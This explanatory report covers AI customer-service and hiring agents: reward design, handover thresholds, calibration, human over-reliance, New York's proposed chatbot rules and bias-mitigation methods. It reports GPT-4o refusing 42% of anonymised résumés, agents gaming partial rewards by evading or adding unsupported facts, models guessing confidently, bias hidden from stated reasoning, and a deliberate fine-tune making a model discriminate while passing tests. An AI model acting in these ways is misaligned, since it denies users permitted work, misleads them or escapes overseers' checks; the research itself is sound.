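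In the simulation, the final model had 11 confirmed errors, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.4. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 1% of the time. However, Keeta chose the final model from four variants after testing them on these same cases, so its result probably looks slightly too good. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between rounds, so retraining may not explain the whole fall from 6.42%.

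The new model also completed fewer simulated cases than GPT-5.4. Keeta may still consider the trade-off worthwhile because full replacement would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%.

### Learning from past staff replies

Many companies have large archives of staff replies, but T-Tech found that these are unreliable training material even when they are correct. Walker could fully verify 74.8% of the factual claims in them, and only 54.8% of replies had no unresolved claim or question. Staff errors affected at most about 5% of the examples that people inspected. More often, the staff had used records that the agent can't see. A model trained to imitate such replies learns to state facts it can't check.

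T-Tech removed the unsupported claims and trained an agent on what remained. That agent addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for an agent trained on filtered GPT-5.5 conversations. Deleting a claim may leave a reply that is accurate but no longer answers the question.

The company then used the verified claims to score the agent's answers instead of giving it replies to copy. During training, the model writes eight responses to each conversation, and the training favours those that score above the group's average. The score is

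reward = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7 × c) + retrieval bonus) × penalties.

Here p measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its claims, and c measures how many of the verified staff claims the answer covers. The method lowers c if the answer misses the customer's need. Without a bonus or penalties, a fully supported answer that covers half of the verified claims scores 1 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.65. An answer that covers all of them but has a p of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.

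Both parts are necessary, as T-Tech's tests of different rewards show:

| Reward | Answers flagged | Responses that addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Support only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Equal balance of the two | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% |

Rewarding the agent only for supported claims made it evasive, while rewarding it only for coverage encouraged it to add unsupported facts. Much of the final improvement came from the penalties. Support specialists commented on 674 answers, and the researchers turned the recurring complaints into ten automatic checks. They replaced an earlier, more general penalty with these checks and a penalty for missing the customer's need, which reduced flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1%. The final version also penalises overlong responses, and 8.6% of its answers were flagged.

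The grader flagged the final agent less often than it flagged GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 addressed the customer's need more often (86.0% vs. 71.5%). In live conversations, reviewers found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers, compared with 5.0% for the agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5.

T-Tech accepts an agent only if fewer than 5% of the reviewed conversation segments contain a critical error. The final agent made critical errors in 0.7% of 722 segments (95% interval 0.3% to 1.6%). The limit isn't very demanding, since the imitation-trained agent also passed, with 3.1%. It also covers only critical errors, while the 12.1% error rate after launch includes less serious ones. T-Tech's agent can only look up information, so these results don't show whether claim-level rewards would also prevent wrong actions, such as refunding the whole order instead of just the kettle.

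## Declining to answer and handing cases to people

An agent that still makes errors after these repairs can avoid some of those errors by deciding fewer cases. It gives each case a confidence score, decides the cases that score above a threshold, and declines the others or hands them to an employee. The share of cases it decides itself is called its coverage.

### Error rate against coverage

Suppose the shop's employees recheck 1,000 of the agent's decisions and find 60 errors. The shop can then sort the cases by confidence and calculate what would have happened at different thresholds:

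| Coverage | Cases the agent decides | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 90% | 900 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 80% | 800 | 27 | 3.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 18 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |

Handing over the least certain 30% removes 42 of the 60 errors (70%) and leaves 18 errors in the other 700 cases, an error rate of 2.6%. If the score were useless, handing over 30% of the cases would remove about 30% of the errors, and the error rate would stay at about 6%. If the score identified errors perfectly, the shop would hand over only the 60 wrong cases and have no errors at 94% coverage.

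The agent would have decided 258 of the 300 handed-over cases correctly, so most of the handovers are unnecessary. They also become less worthwhile as coverage falls. Going from 80% to 70% avoids 9 errors per 100 extra handovers, while going from 70% to 50% avoids only 5 per 100. If employees always decide correctly, a handover pays off when

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the handover.

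If an error costs $50 and a handover costs $4, the agent should hand over any case with more than an 8% chance of an error. In this example, the agent then decides about 70% of cases itself. If an error costs $500, the threshold falls to 0.8%, so using one threshold for all cases is rarely the best choice.

### When confidence is poorly calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if the agent is right in 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level. If the agent reports an average confidence of 99% on the 700 cases it keeps, the shop would expect 7 errors but get 18. Handing the other 300 cases to people would still remove 42 errors, because overconfidence hasn't changed how the cases rank by confidence. But the shop would pick the wrong threshold if it relied on the stated scores. It can correct the scores by having experts label cases at each confidence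 level and replacing the stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level.

The shop needs to check the whole error-coverage curve as well as the calibration. An agent that is right 94% of the time and reports 94% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use that score to choose which cases to hand to a person.

### Where the confidence score comes from

An operator can get a score in three ways:

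- **The model's own assessment.** The operator asks the model how sure it is, or reads the probability the model assigns to its answer. This is cheap and needs no labelled cases.
- **Agreement across repeated answers.** The agent handles the same case several times, and the operator checks how often the results match. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and software has to stop each run before it issues a real refund.
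- **A trained predictor.** Another model learns from past cases that people have labelled as right or wrong. It needs many labels, and they can go out of date.

Checks based on an agent's confidence, its consistency across repeated runs, or a trained error predictor can all miss an error that comes from bad information. If a shop's help page wrongly lists a refund period of 14 days, the agent may be confident in that answer and give it ten times out of ten. A trained predictor would catch the error only if its labeled examples included similar cases.

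In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compared versions of all three methods. Their method generates several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. They calculated how often each method gave a randomly chosen correct answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.50. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, their method scored 0.79, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a trained predictor scored 0.69. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old, and the tasks were answering questions rather than customer service.

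The trained predictor did better in a newer comparison from T-Tech. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, a predictor trained on staff feedback had a precision of 74.7% when judging whether an agent's next action was acceptable, compared with 70.8% for the agent's own confidence. Recall was about the same (73.5% and 73.4%). T-Tech had plenty of labels from the same work the predictor had to judge, which probably helped. T-Tech didn't test agreement across repeated answers, so it's still unclear which source is best for a customer-service agent.

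### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, provide a statistical guarantee even when the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the shop has 99 past requests for which it knows the correct decision. For each request, it looks up the probability that the agent assigned to the correct decision, and it ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. Suppose the 90th is 35%. For a new request, the agent lists every decision that it assigns a probability of at least 35%.

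The probability that the agent assigns to the new request's correct decision is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and if it is, the correct decision is on the list. For the kettle, the agent might assign 92% to a refund and 8% to a refusal, so it would list only the refund and could act. If it assigned 55% and 45%, it would list both and hand the case to a person.

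The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old and new requests would be statistically the same in any order. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, many of the old correct decisions no longer apply, so the guarantee no longer holds. Many unusual requests after Christmas could also invalidate it.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all requests. If 80% of the customers are native speakers, the list could contain the correct decision for 95% of native speakers but only 70% of the others, and the average would still be 90%. The error rate can also exceed 10% among the cases that the agent decides. If half of all lists contain a single decision, and all the lists that omit the correct decision are among them, the agent is wrong in 20% of the cases it decides.

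An operator that wants to limit the error rate among decided cases can test its threshold. In the shop's example, 18 errors in 700 cases give an upper bound of about 3.8% with 95% confidence, so the threshold would meet a 4% limit but not a 3% one. This assumes that the shop chose the threshold before checking these cases and that later requests are similar. If the shop tries many thresholds on the same cases, one may pass by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides corrections for testing many thresholds.

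### Why models guess instead of declining

Models often answer when they should decline, partly because of how developers score them. In September 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a model asked for someone's birthday without having the date. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing earns a higher score on average.

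Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide a large difference in errors. The model o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% of questions correct against 22%. But o4-mini almost never declined to answer and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got only 26% wrong.

OpenAI recommends penalising wrong answers more heavily than declined ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a declined one 0 and a wrong one loses w points, a model with probability p of being right gains by answering only when

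p > w ÷ (1 + w).

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point and 75% with a penalty of 3 points. Even a penalty of 0.05 points would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini.

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis introduced a test of this kind, *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0. The best model in the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Models have improved since then, but confident errors remain common on hard questions. Claude Mythos Preview answered 27% of the questions in one deliberately hard set wrong. The 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini came from different questions, so the two figures can't be used to judge whether models have become better at declining.

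These tests mostly measure what models remember, but a shop's agent can look up an order, so it should rarely need to decline to answer. An agent that declined to decide 52% of refund requests would be of little use.

### How staff corrections taught T-Tech's agent when to act

T-Tech used its employees' everyday corrections to teach an agent which steps it could take alone. The agent works in the same software as the support staff. It receives the last 30 chat messages and the relevant contents of the screen as structured text, and it can open procedures, fill in forms, write to customers, and close or transfer chats. T-Tech introduced it in four stages:

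1. **Logging.** The company recorded how its staff handled requests, typically for a week. It then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict an employee's next action.
2. **Copilot.** The model proposed actions to staff. It could carry out harmless steps, such as opening a screen, but an employee had to accept or correct every critical one, such as sending a message or ending a chat.
3. **Calibration.** A predictor trained on those decisions scored each critical action from 0 to 1. The agent carried out actions above a threshold and passed the others to staff. An employee still had to approve the end of each session.
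4. **Automation.** The agent could complete whole sessions, as long as every critical action scored above the threshold.

The predictor starts as a copy of the same small model and learns to output "accept" or "reject" after reading the situation and the proposed action. The probability it gives to "accept" is the score. T-Tech sets the threshold so that staff would accept a target share of the actions the agent carries out, for example 90%. It first uses past feedback to choose the threshold, then adjusts it during the calibration stage.

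If a session has three critical actions and each independently has a 90% chance of being acceptable, which meets a target of 90% per action, all three are acceptable in only 73% of sessions. But staff also rejected many acceptable suggestions. The researchers examined samples from 9,370 rejections and estimated that 37.2% of the rejected actions were acceptable. In these cases, an employee might only have wanted a softer phrase or an optional extra check. Another 43.2% were model errors, such as opening the wrong procedure or closing a chat too early, and 6.9% came from limits of the system, such as photos that a text-only model can't see. The predictor therefore learns to treat some differences from staff preferences as errors, which probably leads to extra handovers.

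The same corrections also modestly improved the agent's own choices. Adding 40,000 of them to 170,000 ordinary examples raised its accuracy from 14.9% to 25.7% on the kinds of case where staff had rejected a suggestion, and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary cases. The agent still needed a reliable way to hand the difficult cases to a person, because it chose a different action from the employee in about three quarters of them.

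Staff accepted 87% of the agent's proposed clicks and 92% of its proposed transfers, but only 51% of its messages to customers. T-Tech then ran three live experiments, randomly assigning customers to one of two systems and measuring how much time employees actively spent on each customer:

| Comparison | Customers per group | Length | Staff time per customer | Reported change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
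| Staff alone → selective automation | 15,500 | 7 days | 227 → 139 seconds | −39% (−42% to −35%) |
| Scripted chatbot → selective automation | 77,000 | 32 days | 125 → 105 seconds | −16% (−20% to −12%) |
| Required final approval → automatic completion | 17,000 | 7 days | 188 → 150 seconds | −25% (−28% to −23%) |

The reported 25% in the last row doesn't match the times beside it, which imply a 20% fall. The researchers may have divided the difference by the new time instead of the old one.

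In the first experiment, the agent completed 45% of sessions without an employee. This figure includes sessions in which the customer never replied, so, like other self-service rates, it may count some people who gave up. The sessions that staff handled may have become slower. If each customer had one session, an average of 139 seconds across all customers works out to about 253 seconds per session involving staff, up from 227. That would make sense if the agent took the easy cases.

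Trained evaluators scored a random sample of 400 chats a day from each part of the traffic on a scale from 0 to 100, without knowing which system had handled them. Quality did not differ significantly in any experiment. If each group had its own daily sample, a week of scores would be enough to detect a fall of about 2 points, so a large decline in average quality is unlikely. But a few severe errors might barely change the average, and the paper doesn't report an error rate or the quality scores.

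T-Tech trains a separate agent and predictor for each type of request. Rare types stay in copilot mode because they produce too few corrections to train a reliable predictor. If too many customers return, satisfaction falls or staff reject more of the agent's work, software switches that type of request back to copilot mode. The company then collects new corrections and retrains both models. The results come from one company that has standardised procedures and automated only low-risk actions, so they don't show that an agent could safely decide loan applications in the same way.

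### The person who receives the case

The 2.6% error rate in the shop's example covers only the cases that the agent keeps. Customers are also affected by errors in the cases that staff decide:

overall error rate = coverage × agent's error rate + (1 − coverage) × staff error rate.

If employees get 5% of the 300 handed-over cases wrong, they add 15 errors to the agent's 18, and the overall error rate is 3.3%. If they get 14% wrong, they make 42 errors, as many as the agent would have made on those cases, so handing them over doesn't reduce the error rate.

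Employees may repeat the agent's errors if they see its recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations, with names and affiliations on the résumés signalling race. Participants selected applicants of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or received unbiased recommendations from a simulated AI. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Even those who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant sometimes followed them.

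The 90% is the highest figure, not the average. The résumés were also designed to be equally strong, so people had little reason to overrule a recommendation. They might resist one that favoured a clearly weaker applicant. Still, the result should concern employers who rely on human review to remove bias, because biased recommendations matter most when applicants are similarly qualified.

Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before screening applicants. This made them 13% more likely to select people who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status. The improvement is useful but small compared with the effect of the biased recommendations, and an employer would need to check whether it lasts through months of daily screening.

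Other experiments suggest that changing how people review an AI's recommendations can reduce over-reliance on them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them make their own decision first. With 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They over-relied on it less when its answer was easier to check or when a correct solution paid more. An explanation therefore helps most if it makes an error easy to spot. For the kettle, the shop could show the employee the delivery date and the 30-day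 rule side by side.

An employee who sees only the agent's summary can't make that check. If the agent misreads the delivery date and writes that the kettle arrived 40 days ago, the employee will correctly apply the rule to the wrong date and refuse the refund, so both decisions will match because of the same mistake. The agent should hand over the original messages, photos and records along with its summary. T-Tech's staff sometimes rejected a suggestion because they could see a photo or knew about a service outage, and a summary written by the model would have left out this information because the model lacked it.

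Staff also need enough time. If the shop hands over 30% of its 100,000 monthly conversations and each takes six minutes, the work takes 3,000 hours a month, which requires about 20 full-time employees working 150 hours each. With only ten, either the queue grows or each case gets three minutes. Setting the threshold by the agent's error rate alone can therefore make the service worse. In T-Tech's system, one employee supervises several sessions at once, which saves time but requires frequent switching between cases. The researchers report positive comments from staff but didn't measure fatigue.

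To find out whether review still works under these conditions, the shop could mix cases with known errors into its employees' queue. If they correct 30 out of 50, their sensitivity is 60%. A high approval rate doesn't show that review works, because it could mean either that the agent is usually right or that nobody is checking. Similarly, quality didn't measurably change when T-Tech removed the final approval in its third experiment, perhaps because few sessions contained an error by then, or because staff missed the errors that remained.

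### Rules that give customers a route to a person

With a threshold, the agent hands over only the cases in which it is uncertain, so a customer who receives a confident wrong answer needs another way to reach an employee. On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules that would require businesses to provide one. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the city calls the proposal the first of its kind in the United States. Automated systems would have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner". Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it didn't clearly tell customers at the start that they weren't dealing with a person. This would apply to phone menus as well as AI chatbots.

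The proposed right to a person is weaker than some summaries suggest. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people quickly to a human agent if a chatbot can't fulfil their requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, gives more detail:

- If a business offers no way to reach a person, the city presumes that it is breaking the rule, but the business can present evidence to the contrary.
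- Customers should be able to join the queue in a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", and should hear an estimated waiting time.
- If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can choose from seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form or a callback request with a stated time for the answer.

The proposal would also make it a deceptive and unconscionable practice to repeatedly and unreasonably give customers irrelevant or wrong information after promising them service. One wrong answer, like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt, might not qualify. But using a technology would be no defence to violating any rule the department enforces, much as the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. Violators would have to compensate customers and pay fines of $525 for a first violation, rising to $3,500 for repeated ones.

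As evidence of harm, the city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbot users got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes. Current agents can do much more than the chatbots of 2023, so these rates are probably out of date. The gap between request types is still a reason to measure errors separately for each type and to hand some types to people regardless of the agent's confidence. The city also drew on research by a campaign group and Columbia Law School, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

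Other rules depend on how serious the decision is. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only in limited circumstances. When they rely on a contract or the person's consent, they must let that person have a human intervene and contest the decision. A rejected job application could qualify, but a refused $48 refund probably wouldn't. Colorado's new law also lets people request human review. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to trust a system's output too much.

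None of these rights helps much if the employee can't change the outcome. Brinsa gives the example of a representative who listens to a complaint but has no power to reverse the charge. New York's proposal would require businesses to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would reveal some failed conversations that businesses had counted as resolved, but it would miss those where the customer came back after more than 72 hours or not at all.

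## Reducing bias in decisions

An employer that finds bias in its screening agent can change the applications the agent reads, its instructions, the model itself or the way it uses the agent's scores:

| Method | What it changes | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing attributes | Software deletes names, pronouns and similar details from the application | The text of the application |
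| Anti-bias instructions | The prompt tells the model to ignore race, gender and so on | Control of the prompt |
| Fixed scoring criteria | The model scores listed qualifications instead of forming an overall impression | Criteria that matter for the job |
| Internal edit | Software alters the model's calculations while it reads | Access to the model's internals |
| Retraining | New training examples or goals change the model's weights | The weights and suitable data |
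| Threshold adjustment | The employer moves the score an applicant needs | Scores and usually each applicant's group |

Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from simulated decisions. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of real applicants' outcomes before and after an operator introduced one of these methods.

### Removing names and other attributes

Removing names reduces bias when the name is the only sign of an attribute such as gender. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 Japanese-format résumés under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10. When software replaced the names with a placeholder, the gap almost disappeared, as expected, because the male and female versions were then identical.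 The result confirms that the software found every name, but it doesn't show whether removing names works on résumés with other signs of gender.

GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the applications in which a placeholder replaced the name, apparently because the placeholder marked the applicant as a private person and triggered the model's safety filter. An employer should check for such refusals before relying on name removal.

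Even without a name, a real résumé usually contains clues to the applicant's ethnicity and gender. Most readers could guess the ethnicity of an applicant in Singapore whose résumé lists English and Malay as languages, membership of a kompang (Malay drum) ensemble and volunteering at a mosque. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added details like these to 100 artificial résumés without names, making 4,000 versions. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone. Languages revealed nothing about gender, but the model could identify gender from activities, volunteering and hobbies together almost as well as it identified ethnicity from languages.

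The 18 models that Tan and colleagues tested tended to rank the résumé versions suggesting Chinese or White men highest and those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants lowest. The researchers chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less about ethnicity and gender. But deleting every such detail would also delete qualifications, such as the ability to speak Malay when an employer serves Malay-speaking customers.

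Removing names leaves in place other wording that can contribute as much to bias. In the salary tests by Keita and colleagues, the name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third to three fifths of the salary gap between men and women where their effect was measurable. Descriptions such as "people manager" and "technical lead" accounted for the rest.

### Instructing the model to ignore attributes

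Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two techniques on seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. One was to ask the model to give reasons for its answer. The other was to tell it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. The models read 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns, then rated each applicant's qualifications, decided whether to hire them and proposed a salary. They did this with neither technique, with each one alone and with both.

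Neither technique reliably reduced the differences between genders. Both worked best on pay, where most of the models favoured men, but even there the results varied by model. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire an applicant, depending on the prompt and the set of names.

The study's results reveal little about how much the techniques helped, because its bias score is 1 − p, where p is the p-value for the difference between two genders. Suppose a model gives 3,000 answers for each gender and hires about half of the applicants. Cutting the gap by two fifths, from 5 percentage points to 3, would lower the score only from 0.9999 to 0.98.

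In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that an anti-bias instruction can seem to work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one. They gave models the résumés of IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest set out principles of fair hiring. In the simple test, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models.

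The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap grew to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B and was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones, and generally smaller gaps favoured women over men. Deleting the diversity statements from Meta's text made little difference. The commercial models' racial gap disappeared when they wrote brief reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

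The bias was not visible in the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning.

Some of the increase in bias may have come from harder decisions rather than weaker instructions. In the simple test, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, so few were close enough to rejection for a name to matter. In the realistic setting, they accepted 40% to 83%. Employers should therefore test an agent with the prompt and acceptance rate they intend to use.

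The test by Hoffstedde and colleagues broadly confirms these results on newer models. Telling the models to ignore names and gender lowered the average gap from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. The margin of error also allows for a reduction of about two fifths, and the test used only one wording of the instruction.

Some evidence also supports using instructions. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) reports that they made recommendations fairer across 12 combinations of models and prompts, though some recommendations then leaned too far towards one group, for example by offering women news about empowerment. Recommending news is different from rejecting applicants, so this doesn't outweigh the hiring results. Keita and colleagues tried a less direct approach, telling the model that it was a senior expert with fairness training. Compared with an ordinary recruiter's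 role, this widened the pay gap in some models and narrowed it in others. Instructions take almost no effort to try, but an employer shouldn't assume that they work.

### Fixed scoring criteria

An employer can have the model score specific qualifications, such as years of relevant experience, and let ordinary software combine the scores. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied this approach in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as correct, then added an artificial advantage for men and trained models on the biased scores.

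Models that used a general numerical summary of each application's text inherited most of the bias. If the past scores are on average b points too high for men and b points too low for women, then

bias in the new scores = bias without the distortion + 2 × b × g,

where g measures how strongly the summary changes when the same application appears to come from a man instead of a woman. It was 0.91 on a scale where 1 means that the summary reveals gender completely. With b = 1, the models would therefore add 1.82 points of bias. If a set of criteria lowered g to 0.2, the same past scores would add only 0.4 points.

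Isley and colleagues had language models score each application against hundreds of criteria on topics such as coursework, grades and recommendation letters. Models trained on these scores chose groups of students that were better qualified and more balanced by gender. The result is encouraging, but the bias was artificial and simple, and the method depends on experts choosing relevant criteria.

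The criteria can also prevent bias that doesn't come from past decisions. Isley and colleagues discuss a hiring algorithm at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that the algorithm learned this from biased hiring, but they point out that missing information could have had the same effect, because a model that lacks information about a relevant qualification may use gender as a substitute. A good set of criteria supplies that information, which removing gender doesn't do.

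Listing broad criteria in the prompt is not enough to remove bias. Hoffstedde and colleagues asked for separate scores for relevance and experience, and female names still had an advantage. Anzenberg and colleagues gave general models fixed criteria, such as relevant industry experience, and still found low impact ratios. Narrow questions with checkable answers probably leave less room for bias than a request to rate "experience" from 1 to 10.

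### Editing the model's internal representation

While a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Karvonen and Marks edited these numbers to neutralise the part that varies with race or gender:

1. They ran the model on artificial texts about people from two groups and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
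2. They subtracted one average from the other, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model read a résumé, software moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u,

where v·u is the activation's position along u. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the averages for White and Black names lie at 12 and 8, so b is 10. If u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (5, 10), the activation's position is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The edit changes v to (4.4, 9.2), whose position is 10. It leaves alone any information that doesn't lie along u, and since it treats every application the same way, the employer doesn't need to know anyone's race or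 gender.

In the realistic tests, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It worked even when the only sign of race on a résumé was membership of the alumni network of Morehouse, a historically Black college, or of a mostly White university such as Emory. It did so even though the researchers had derived the direction from different signals in artificial texts.

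The edit had side effects, though. The table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of applicants it accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU, before → after | Applicants accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
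| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to removing bias, but this can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. Even if the model had gaps of 12 points by both race and gender, and the edit raised everyone to the level of the most favoured group, acceptance would rise by only 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient, so an employer would have to reset the acceptance threshold and check whether the model still picks the right people.

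Other studies of internal edits are less encouraging. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested a similar edit on models that make recommendations. Removing the gender direction made the models' activations less sensitive to gender but increased the difference between their recommendations for men and women. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) found that information about gender can remain in patterns that simple edits miss. On Llama-2-7B, a more thorough edit removed more of this information but made predictions of a person's profession from the activations 6.7 points less accurate. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can worsen others, so a test after an edit for race should also cover gender, age and disability.

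Operators that use closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude can't make these edits themselves, because they have no access to the activations.

### Retraining

A developer can retrain a model on data in which each case appears once for each group, always with the same correct decision. The developer can also give more weight in training to underrepresented combinations of group and outcome, or add a penalty for unequal results. Xian, Wan and Zhao note in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) that researchers have mostly applied such methods to small models with public weights, because the methods are expensive and require access to the model's internals.

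Most employers therefore depend on the developer's training. In paired tests by Gao and colleagues, the older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 percentage points, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Better training is a plausible explanation, but the models also differ in many other ways. An employer that switches models should repeat its bias tests, because the gap can change direction.

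Retraining for another purpose could also bring bias back. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially distinctive names. The model's approval rates showed no racial bias, but its activations differed by race, increasingly so in later layers. When the researchers magnified that difference and added it to the activations, the model reversed nearly all of its decisions in some tests. They also trained the model to discriminate consistently by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its roughly 12 billion parameters.

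These deliberate attacks show that a model can pass a paired test while keeping information that later training could make it use. They don't show that the model would discriminate in normal use, because the signal was added on purpose and was at least five times its natural size.

### Overcorrection

Efforts to remove a bias against one group can create a bias in its favour. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks and found 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. Training against discrimination may have overcorrected and caused these biases, but nobody has tested this by comparing models that differ only in that training. Biases in the training text could also be responsible.

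An employer's wording can add to the effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that when job advertisements used inclusive language, most models scored non-White candidates higher than White ones, by up to 2.03 points for Gemma 3. In the tests by Gerszberg and colleagues, one Llama 2 model was up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of the prompts meant to reduce bias. An employer that tests only for discrimination against women and minorities would miss these gaps. Some people regard them as a fair correction for past discrimination, but an employer should adopt such a policy deliberately and openly, and check that it's legal.

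### Adjusting thresholds afterwards

Suppose an agent's scores would lead an employer to interview 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. The employer could keep the total at 102 interviews and see equal numbers of men and women by raising the score threshold for men and lowering it for women until it selects 51 of each. Nine more women and nine fewer men would then get interviews.

Operators can equalise error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but this can make decisions less reliable for one of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a tool that labels people "high-risk" when 50% of group A and 30% of group B really are. With the same threshold for both groups, the tool raises false alarms more often in group A. Lowering B's threshold raises its false-alarm rate to 26.9%, the same as A's. The tool then misses fewer high-risk people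 in B, but only 53.9% of its "high-risk" labels in that group are correct, down from 68.5%. Overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%.

The loss of accuracy depends on how much the attribute adds to the other information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2021 study by Rodolfa and colleagues, which found that the loss was usually small in criminal justice, education and housing programmes.

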